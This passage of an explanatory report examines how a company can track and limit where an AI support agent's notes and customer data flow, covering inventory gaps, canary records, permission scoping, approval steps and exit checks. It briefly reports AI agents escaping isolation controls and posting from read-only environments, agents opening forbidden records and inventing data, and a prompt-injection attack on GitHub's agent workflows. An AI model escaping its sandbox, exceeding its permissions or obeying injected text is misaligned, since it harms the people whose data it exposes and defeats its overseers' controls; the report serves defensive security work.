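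In the paper's illustration, σφ is 0.10. If the company retires 5% of the tools each month, the total eventually grows by 5% a month and doubles about every 14 months. If it retires 15%, the total levels off at ten per employee. Canale and Soulis chose these values to show the possible outcomes. They know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any organization has passed the threshold. The surveys they cite show that unapproved AI use is common. However, some of the figures, including an estimate that security teams see only about a third of their organization's AI, come from companies that sell tools for finding unapproved AI.

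Data-flow inventories are hard to build in practice even without exponential growth. Suppose an employee's agent writes a script in March that copies the ticket table to a shared folder every night, and the employee removes the agent in April. The script would keep copying tickets, and because it is ordinary software that contacts no AI service, nothing about it should trigger Agent Detector.

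## Why a missing flow is a worse error than a false one

The leftover script would be a missing edge in the company's inventory, so a search for ways data can get out could overlook a real one. A cancelled job still listed there would be a false edge, which could make the search report a way out that doesn't exist.

### What each error does to a search

An extra arrow may lead a search to more places, but can't take away any that it already reaches. Let E and F be two sets of arrows, and let R(E) be the places that the agent's text can reach along the arrows in E. Then

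if E ⊆ F, R(E) ⊆ R(F).

Suppose the inventory F contains every real flow (the set E) and a few false ones. If a search of F finds no path to anyone outside the company, the agent's text can't reach anyone outside. If it does find a path, the alarm may be needless, because the path may depend on a false flow. If F instead lacks some real flows but has no false ones, every path the search finds is real, but an empty result doesn't show that the text stays inside the company. A false flow can therefore cause only a needless alarm, while a missing flow can make an agent look safe when its text can reach outsiders.

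Some mistakes produce both errors. If the inventory lists the weekly extract as going to the finance team when it really goes to the vendor, it includes a false flow to finance and omits the real one to the vendor.

*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) points out that a program analysis tool that overlooks a call may miss a leak, but may also raise a false alarm because it misses a check that makes the data safe. A plain search of a flow graph ignores such checks, so a missing flow can't cause a false alarm there.

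Suppose the support company's inventory lacks the weekly extract. The search from the agent then reaches five places instead of six and misses the vendor. Across the whole graph, the number of connections drops from 22 to 18, because the customer records, the agent, the tickets and the warehouse all lose their connection to the vendor. The company acts on the search results by removing the contractor from the chat channel and bringing its backups in-house. A new search then finds no outsiders, but the vendor still gets its file every Friday, including the agent's notes if somebody has added that column.

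A false arrow is much easier to deal with than a missing one. Suppose the inventory has an arrow from the warehouse to an auditor who stopped receiving data last year. The search reports the auditor, so an analyst opens the settings of the job that sent the data, sees that it is switched off and deletes the arrow, which might take ten minutes. When an arrow is missing, nobody has a reason to look for it.

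Volunteers ran into the same problem in November 2026 while shortening a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written largely by an AI system, by deleting definitions and lemmas that nothing else used. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, explain that an incomplete list of uses produces "false zeros, never false non-zeros". Of 454,574 items that no other file used, 96.5% were used inside their own file. One of the researchers deleted eight items after a text search missed some of their uses, and had to restore six of them three minutes after the deletion took effect. That mistake was easy to notice because it broke the proof's build, whereas nothing breaks when a company wrongly concludes that its data can't reach a vendor.

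The missing flow can also start at the agent itself. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that in 2026, OpenAI agents posted to public sites from an environment that should have limited them to reading the web.

### Five paths of four flows

A small calculation shows how much a few gaps matter. Suppose five paths lead from an agent to outsiders, each path consists of four flows, and no two paths share a flow. Suppose also that the company has recorded each of the 20 flows with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Then:

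- the chance that a given path is fully visible is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81
- the chance that no path is visible is (1 − 0.95⁴)⁵ ≈ 0.0002
- the chance that at least one path is hidden is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The analyst will almost certainly find a path, but probably not all of them. Because the paths share no flows, closing the ones the analyst finds does not close the others. After the company has closed every path it can see, a second search finds nothing, but there is still a 64% chance that a path remains open. The staff have some reason to trust the second search because the first one found real leaks.

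Better records help slowly at first:

| Chance of recording each flow | A given path is visible | No path is visible | At least one path is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.005 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.0002 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 | Under 0.000001 | 0.18 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | Under 0.000001 | 0.02 |

To bring the chance of a hidden path below 5%, the company would have to miss no more than about one flow in 400.

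An inventory is also more likely to miss an outsider that receives data through fewer flows. In an earlier study that Takamatsu and colleagues summarize, an item with k links is missed entirely with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, where q is the chance of recording each link. If each flow has a 95% chance of being recorded, the storage company, which receives data through three flows, would be missing from the graph in only about one in 8,000 inventories. The analytics vendor, which receives one file from one job, would be missing in one in 20.

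### Gaps with a common cause

The assumption that flows are missed independently is doubtful. Gaps tend to cluster in informal arrangements and vendor-run systems, so overlooking one product can mean missing many flows.

Suppose the company has recorded all its internal flows, and the last flow of each of the five paths runs through the same vendor's file-sharing service. There is a 20% chance that the inventory omits that service. On average the company has still recorded 95% of the flows, but the chance that at least one path is hidden falls from 64% to 20%. The chance that all five are hidden rises from about 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 5, because the company now misses either all of the paths or none. If it misses all of them, the first search finds nothing, so there is no known leak that might prompt anyone to look further.

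Rafieian and colleagues provide some evidence that real gaps cluster around shared causes. They ran Java programs and compared their calls with the call graphs from three widely used analysis tools. A call that happens at run time but isn't in the graph is a definite miss. They found 1,459 misses and traced 151 directly to a cause in the tool, and a manual check confirmed all 151. They then matched another 1,227 to the same causes. The three largest groups covered almost half of the matched misses. The matching was approximate, since only 86 of the 100 misses they re-analysed belonged in their assigned group.

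Because missed flows cluster, finding one can also help defenders find others. Rafieian and colleagues added warnings to the tools where they stop analyzing a piece of code. Warnings learned from some programs flagged between 74% and 92% of the misses in other programs. If the support company discovers an unrecorded webhook, it should therefore check every webhook in the same product, and probably everything else the same team has set up.

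### The case against recording too much

Avoiding missing flows can't be the only goal, because an inventory could meet it by including every possible arrow. The support company's eight places and people allow 56 arrows. A graph with all 56 would show that everything can reach everything, so nobody could use it to decide anything. If the company's agent system took its list of ticket readers from that graph, it would also block useful work by stopping nearly every note that mentioned a customer.

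When leaks are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, calls this base-rate problem a main cause of alert fatigue. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 recorded paths carry sensitive data outside, and a check flags all 10 along with 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers get about 60 alerts, of which about 50 are false. In a graph with billions of edges, like the one Jha and Aydin describe at Meta, one false edge in a thousand would mean millions of false edges.

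People respond to false alarms by looking less carefully. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) cites a finding that 64% of security teams feel overwhelmed by false positives, and notes that analysts often ignore alerts, disable rules or pass alerts to colleagues. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection rules, the exceptions people add to silence false alarms accumulate and persist.

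A false edge can't hide a path in the graph, but it can lead a tired reviewer to add an exception that does, which is the best argument against treating a missing edge as the worse error. If a support manager gets the same needless alarm about the vendor every Friday, they may mark the vendor as safe, and that exception will still suppress the alarm when someone adds the notes column to the extract.

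Meta's tracing tool has a similar weak point. Meta found that raw data-flow signals were too complex for the people who had to use them, so it built the tool to let developers or automatic rules exclude places that don't hold the data in question. Excluding a place also drops everything downstream of it, which saves a lot of work, but a wrong exclusion can hide a whole branch of the graph. As a safeguard, Meta has developers add separate controls on the data.

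A company can avoid part of this trade-off by keeping doubtful flows in the inventory and marking them as unconfirmed. It can then base its everyday alerts on confirmed flows, so that reviewers don't get too many alerts. Before it concludes that an agent's text can't get out, it should search all the flows, including the unconfirmed ones. That search happens rarely, perhaps when the company deploys an agent or changes the agent's access, so the company can accept spending a few hours on false alarms.

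### Soundness and "soundiness"

Researchers who build program analysis tools have argued about the same trade-off for years. They call an analysis sound if it covers everything the program could do, and precise if it adds little that the program never does. Livshits and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that didn't leave something out on purpose.

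The designers of these tools usually know how to cover the missing parts. JavaScript's "eval" instruction, for example, runs any text as code. If the text can't be determined in advance, a sound tool has to allow for the possibility that eval might do anything, and the results become too vague or too large to use. Most tools therefore treat eval as doing nothing. Livshits and colleagues proposed the word "soundy" for an analysis that covers most of a language fully but leaves out a few specific features known to experts.

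They asked researchers to state what an analysis leaves out and to measure how much that matters for the programs it examines. A tool that is sound except for one feature isn't much help if nearly every real program uses that feature. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found that even tools that use a deliberately generous method to list possible calls included only 21% to 67% of the methods that ran during five minutes of random use. The paper questions the field's emphasis on precision for this reason.

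A missing edge does the most harm when a flow graph is used as a proof. The manifesto says that most uses of program analysis, including security analyses and general bug detectors, can tolerate gaps, but it contrasts bug detectors with verifiers, which have to prove that a program can't go wrong. A flow graph can be used to find leaks or to prove that there are none. If the support company uses its graph to look for leaks, a missing edge means it misses one leak, and it is still better off than without the graph. If it gives the agent access to payment data because the graph has no path to an outsider, it is treating the graph as a proof, and one missing edge can make that proof invalid.

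The manifesto's request for stated omissions is easy to adapt. The support company's report could list the ticket system, the warehouse and the backups as searched, and mail forwarding, staff spreadsheets and anything the vendor does with its copy as not searched. The conclusion would then be "no recorded path in these systems". This would give a manager some idea of what to ask next, which "no path" alone would not.

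### Looking for missing flows with marked records

A company can also test its inventory by adding a harmless marked record to its data and seeing where it turns up. The record might describe an invented customer with an email address the company uses nowhere else. If a stranger sends a message to that address, the record has travelled along a flow that someone at the company should be able to explain.

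*CanaryTrap* (Farooqi, Musa and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study what Facebook apps did with users' data. The researchers gave each of 1,024 apps its own email address in December 2018 and monitored the addresses for more than a year. Addresses given to 16 apps received mail from senders that the researchers couldn't match to the app. Nine of those apps had disclosed a relationship with the sender, such as a partnership, and seven had not. Three of the addresses received spam or scams.

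Farooqi and colleagues also used the method to test promises to delete data. They tried to contact the developers of 100 apps to request deletion, and reached 87. Of the 29 that confirmed deletion, 13 sent more email afterwards. A company could check a vendor's deletion promises in the same way.

The researchers also tried a design that needed 64 addresses instead of 1,024. It arranged the apps in a grid and gave each app two addresses, one shared across its row and one shared across its column. Mail from the same sender to both addresses would identify the app. The design caught only 9 of the 16 apps, mostly because apps didn't treat the two addresses alike.

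A marked record that reaches an outsider proves that a flow exists, but one that doesn't turn up can't prove that there is none. An app that stored an invented customer's address, or used it only to match a person across databases, would never send an email to it. The analytics vendor probably wouldn't either, so the support company would have to ask it to search its files. A marker in the ticket notes doesn't test a flow that copies other fields or doesn't run during the test. An agent may also leave the marker out when it summarizes the marked text.

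### Estimating how many flows are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects reviewers have missed. A company could treat two ways of finding data flows as its two catches. If one list has n₁ flows, the other has n₂ and m flows are on both, the estimated total is

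N = n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose interviews identify 60 flows, exported settings show 80, and 48 are on both lists. The settings include 48 of the 60 flows from the interviews, or 80%. If the 80 flows in the settings are also 80% of all flows, the total is 100. The two lists together contain 92 different flows, so about eight are missing from both.

The estimate can be too high or too low. False entries raise it, because a flow that doesn't exist makes one list longer without adding to the overlap. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a text search of the proof's source files with the compiler's complete record of uses. About 18% of the matches that a simple search found between files were false, and the estimate came out 22% too high. The true number was 74,660, but the usual 95% confidence interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the estimate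 is close.

The estimate also assumes that finding a flow one way doesn't change the chance of finding it the other way. But people probably remember the large official flows best, and those are also the easiest to find in exported settings. The overlap is then larger than the estimate assumes, so the estimate is too low and the inventory looks more complete than it is.

Flows that neither method can find don't affect the estimate. If the company above also had 30 flows in staff spreadsheets and vendors' own systems, and neither interviews nor settings could reveal them, the formula would still give 100.

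Even when the share of missing flows is known, correcting for it can make the count less accurate if the flows aren't missing at random. In the earlier study of citations in mathematics textbooks, 821 items had no citations. When the researchers removed a tenth of the links at random, a simple count gave 889, and a correction brought it back to 821.4. When they removed citations between books instead, the simple count was 878 and the same correction gave 494.3, much further from 821 than the uncorrected count. A company whose missing flows are mostly in vendor-run systems is closer to the second case.

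Even a good total wouldn't tell the support company which flows are missing. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), a paper on testing software before release, argues for estimating how likely a user is to run into a remaining defect rather than how many defects remain. The Good-Turing estimate, from work by Good that credits the idea to Turing, gives a similar kind of probability. If s kinds of thing appear exactly once in a sample of n observations, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about s/n.

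*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies this reasoning to testing in general, and includes undiscovered flows of sensitive information among the things a test might reveal. The support company could pick 200 outbound transfers at random from its network logs and identify the flow behind each. If six flows appeared only once, the next transfer it picked would have about a 3% chance of belonging to a flow it hadn't seen.

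That figure gives most weight to flows that run often. A yearly export might account for one transfer in 100,000, so it would hardly change the estimate even if it contained every customer's bank details. *STADS* (2018) uses the Good-Turing estimate to decide when to stop automated testing. It shows that the estimate gives an upper bound on the risk of an undiscovered error only within the space that the testing tool searches. For the support company, that space is its own network logs, which may not include the webhook's messages.

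## Limits that work with an incomplete inventory

The support company will probably never have a complete list of its data flows, but it knows what its agent may read and write because it set those permissions. Any path that carries customer records out through the agent starts with a read and a write that those permissions allow, and ends with a step across the company's boundary. Limits at either end can work even if nobody has recorded the steps in between.

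Suppose that, without any limits, the agent would copy a bank account number from a customer record into a ticket note. The table shows whether each limit keeps that copy from the three outsiders.

| Limit | Analytics vendor | Contractor | Storage company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't read payment details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's notes go into a separate database | Yes | Yes | Only if the off-site backups leave that database out |
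| A person approves before the webhook runs | No | If the approver notices the number | No |
| The ticket system and warehouse can connect only to approved destinations | No, the vendor is approved | Only if the chat service isn't approved | No, the storage company is approved |
| A program checks data as it leaves | If it recognizes the number or drops the notes | Only if the webhook goes through the check | No |

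The backups also contain the customer records themselves, so only encryption can keep the number from the storage company entirely.

### Giving the agent less to read

Data that the agent never receives can't appear in its notes. The company could remove payment details from what the agent's account can look up. For refunds, it could add a tool that pays the account on file and returns only "refund sent". No job could then copy payment details out of a note, whether or not the job is in the inventory. Details that a customer types into a ticket are an exception, because the agent can still repeat them. The nightly job copies those anyway.

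The limit has to be in the account's permissions, because an instruction to the agent is much weaker. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that fill in web forms. Each agent had a summary of the user's details that lacked one required item. It could also open more sensitive records, and the form encouraged it to add more. When the instructions named the permitted sources and told the agent to leave other fields blank, it disclosed less in most scenarios, but it often opened the forbidden records anyway. The share of tasks completed fell from 52.8% to 29.8%.

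A permission limit can leave the same kind of gap, which an agent may fill by guessing. On the job application form, three of the six models made up an email address in every run. An invented account number in a support note could send a refund to the wrong person, even though it wouldn't be a leak.

How narrow the permissions can be depends on how well the company can predict what each task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on office tasks at an invented company with 15 possible permissions. Compared with granting every permission, setting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding a small model that chose permissions from each task's description raised this to 84.4%, although that figure includes permissions the model removed by mistake. It withheld something the task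 needed in 21% of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but it also granted more permissions that the tasks didn't need. Neither model met the limit Noyan had set beforehand, which was that a usable system should stay below 10%. A support agent is an easier case because it does the same few tasks all day, so someone can set its permissions by hand.

A company can also limit how much an agent reads in total. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway that sits in front of a database and gives each approved task a budget of distinct facts. The gateway counts the new facts in each query's result and releases the result only if they fit the budget. Splitting a request into pages or handing part of it to another agent doesn't increase the budget, and repeating a query doesn't use any of it.

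The protection was slow and restrictive in Wu's tests. Queries took between 21.8 and 144 times as long as direct ones, and the gateway accepted only 55% of 40 queries written by language models that Wu had set aside for testing. The gateway also works on periodic copies for reporting, so it wouldn't suit a support agent that needs today's orders. An agent can still infer things from yes-or-no answers, and a single bank account number would fit within any budget large enough to be useful. This kind of limit makes a leak smaller, so it is most useful against an agent that starts reading thousands of records.

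Read limits also don't cover results that someone else has produced. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) points out that blocking a database column does nothing when a system stores a legitimate result and later serves it to a person or program with less access. If a finance agent saved a refund summary in memory it shares with the support agent, the support agent could find the account number there.

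### A separate place for the agent's notes

The support company could store the agent's notes in a separate database and show them to staff beside the ticket. The accounts that run outbound jobs would have no permission to read that database. At present, any job that copies whole tickets also copies the agent's notes. With separate storage, a job could read the notes only if someone granted it access, even if nobody had recorded that the job exists.

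A separate table in the ticket database would be less safe, because snapshots would include it and a job with a broad role could read it as soon as it was created. The notes also need their own backup, either kept in-house or encrypted with a key that the storage company can't access.

GitHub uses a related design for Agentic Workflows, the feature Noma attacked in the demonstration described earlier. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the agent can read the project but can only queue proposed changes. After the agent finishes, fixed checks reject kinds of change that the workflow doesn't allow, enforce a maximum number of changes, and remove secrets and other unwanted content. A separate job with write access then makes only the changes that pass.

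The queue protects data only as well as the checks at the end of it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that a workflow may publish approved kinds of output automatically, so the settings determine whether a person reviews them first. Noma's attack worked through a public comment, which the agent had permission to post. If the support company let notes move from the separate database into tickets after a check, it would also have to decide whether a person does the checking.

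No published study appears to measure how much separate storage hinders everyday work. The finance team's reports would no longer include what the agent wrote, and someone would have to maintain a second database. Staff would probably also paste useful sentences from the agent's notes into tickets, where the nightly job would copy them.

### Approval before an automation runs

An approval step lets the agent make a change but holds any automation that the change would set off. When Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, pushes changes to a pull request, by default the project's workflows don't run until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub advises people to inspect the changes first, because workflows can have access to secrets. In 2026, GitHub extended the approval step to pull requests from its own automation account (*Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*).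 Previously, those pull requests couldn't run workflows at all, so people could accidentally merge them without the usual tests.

The credential determines whether the approval step applies. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that an automation causes with the project's built-in token don't start workflows, while opening or updating a pull request starts workflows that wait for approval. Two kinds of event, designed to start workflows on request, always do so. If the automation uses a personal access token or an app's token, pull request workflows run without the approval prompt. A similar rule at the support company could fail in the same way if the agent worked under an employee's account.

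Administrators can also switch off the approval step. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced that option because waiting for approval delays the test results for Copilot's work. *Safe Outputs* lists approving a waiting workflow among the actions an agent can request, so a careless configuration could leave the decision to another agent.

A central rule is more useful than a single approval button when the inventory is incomplete. In June 2026, GitHub began previewing rules that let administrators allow someone to change a project but not start its workflows. Such a rule covers every workflow in the chosen projects, including forgotten ones, and a trial mode shows what it would block. If the ticket system had an equivalent, the agent's notes wouldn't trigger the webhook or any other automation that responds to changes. Otherwise, the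 company has to add a condition to each automation it knows about. Neither option affects the nightly job, because it runs on a schedule.

People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in the study of paid testers mentioned earlier, refusals of a dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Some of those rejections are presumably about the quality of the plan, but people do seem to pay more attention to larger, less frequent questions. So the support company would do better to decide once whether the webhook may carry the agent's notes than to ask someone to approve each note.

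A program can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. In a separate test, even after improvements, it missed 7% of the attacks designed to get past it. It also checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination. The company's internal ticket system would probably count as trusted, so this check wouldn't stop the note.

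### Services between the agent and the outside

An agent's sandbox often lists the services the agent may contact, and those services can usually reach places the agent can't. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) warns that "everything on that list brings its own reach with it". GitLab was responding to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI models under evaluation got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. That incident involved a compromised service, but an ordinary data flow, such as the support company's webhook, can carry data out without any compromise.

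InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* describes a closer parallel. In several attacks on coding agents, the agent stayed inside its sandbox but changed files or settings that trusted software outside it later used. The nightly job also picks up what the agent has written, but it copies the text without acting on it.

GitLab makes four recommendations, which the support company can adapt to its ticket system:

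- Block functions that the client never uses. The agent needs to read tickets and add notes, so its account shouldn't be able to create webhooks, add watchers or export data.
- Limit what the service itself can reach. GitLab's example is a service that downloads software packages, which should connect only to the package registries it serves. The ticket system might need only the mail server and the chat service.
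- Monitor the service for unusual activity, such as long connections or large outward transfers. This helps against an intruder, but an extra account number won't make the weekly extract look unusual.
- Treat an internal service as internet-facing if an untrusted program can reach it. For the support company, this means securing the ticket system as if strangers could connect to it directly.

The second recommendation helps most with flows that nobody has recorded. If the ticket system and the warehouse can connect only to approved destinations, a forgotten job that sends data anywhere else will fail. Whoever relied on it will probably complain, and the company will learn about the flow without having to look for it. But this limit leaves the known paths open, because the vendor and the storage company need to be on the approved list, and so does the chat service unless the company gives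 up the webhook.

A company that sets up such a list will break some useful jobs. A yearly export might fail when the auditors need it. Logging connections for a while before blocking any would identify the frequent ones. GitHub has started this way, and its network firewall for workflows so far only logs traffic. Someone also has to maintain the list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability.

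Cutting off all connections would be simpler, but *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) argues that it makes many tasks impractical. Tuttle's employer, Vercel, sells a firewall that runs outside the agent's machine, where the agent can't switch it off. For ordinary encrypted connections, the firewall checks the destination but doesn't read the contents, so it couldn't distinguish an extract with four harmless columns from one that includes the notes. The support company also can't install a firewall inside a ticket system it rents, so there it depends on whatever restrictions the provider offers.

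### Checks where data leaves

A check at the exit examines data just before it goes to an outsider. The company doesn't need to know how the data got there, but it does need to know that the exit exists. It helps to combine the check with a list of approved destinations, so that data can leave only through exits the company has approved.

Cheong and colleagues tested a check of this kind on web forms. Before an agent submitted a form, a separate model compared each field with the material the user had provided and cleared any optional field whose contents didn't come from that material. Excess disclosure, scored by amount and sensitivity combined, fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. Disclosure of other people's details fell from 43.9% to 1.4%. The agents completed 65% of the tasks with or without the check.

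The check never cleared required fields, because clearing them would have made the form fail. One model put an employer's name and a job title into a required field about work experience, and both went through. The check also came too late to prevent the agent from reading the sensitive records. Cheong and colleagues argue that human approval at this point has a similar weakness, because the person sees a form that already looks complete.

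A simpler check would prevent most leaks through the weekly extract. A short program could drop every column except the four in the vendor's contract. If a colleague added the notes column without telling anyone, the vendor still wouldn't receive it. A free-text column that the contract allows would need a redactor, which would have the gaps described earlier. The labels described earlier would also help if they were still attached to the data at that point. A marked test record would show whether the check works.

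The company could also have someone approve the file. In May 2026, GitHub gave npm, a public library of software packages, a similar optional step that holds a new package until someone separately approves it. One approval a week, with any change in the columns highlighted, is far more likely to get proper attention than hundreds a day.

The webhook and the backups are harder to check. If the company rents both the ticket system and the chat service, it would have to send the webhook through a proxy, a program in between that can remove fields or reject messages. Tuttle describes this approach for agents' own requests. Removing data from a backup would defeat its purpose, which is to keep a complete copy.

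The tests described earlier showed that checking an agent's final answer does not replace checking the data that leaves. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* cites the AgentLeak benchmark, in which messages between agents leaked sensitive data at a rate of 68.8%, compared with 27.2% for final outputs. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

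An agent that can read very little and has to wait for approval may not be worth having. Some measurements support this objection. Almost half of the queries in Wu's test failed, and agents completed far fewer tasks under Cheong and colleagues' strictest instructions. Approval also takes time. Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who use automated review submit about 25% more pull requests than those who don't, although the people who chose it may already have been more productive.

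Other results suggest that agents often receive much more than they need. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the fewest personal details a model needed from real chat messages to answer as well as before. GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details when they were replaced by placeholders that a program filled in again afterwards. A very small model could do without only 19.3%. The search tried many versions of each message and kept the one that worked with the fewest details, so a company that sets its limits in advance should expect to withhold less.

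Zhou and colleagues also asked the models to choose which details to withhold, and the models tended to share too much. A company therefore shouldn't leave this choice to the agent. The company can test whether the agent needs a field by removing it from the agent's view, running a few hundred old tickets, and seeing which ones the agent can no longer handle.

How much usefulness an agent loses under a read limit depends heavily on its work. The support agent can explain a late delivery without seeing a bank account number, and the refund tool handles most of the cases where the number matters. An agent that investigates failed payments would lose much of its value under the same limit, so its notes would need separate storage. It makes sense for the support company to start with read limits and separate storage, because they apply even to flows that nobody has found and don't require staff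 to approve anything during the day. The column check on the weekly extract is also easy to add and doesn't require changing the agent.
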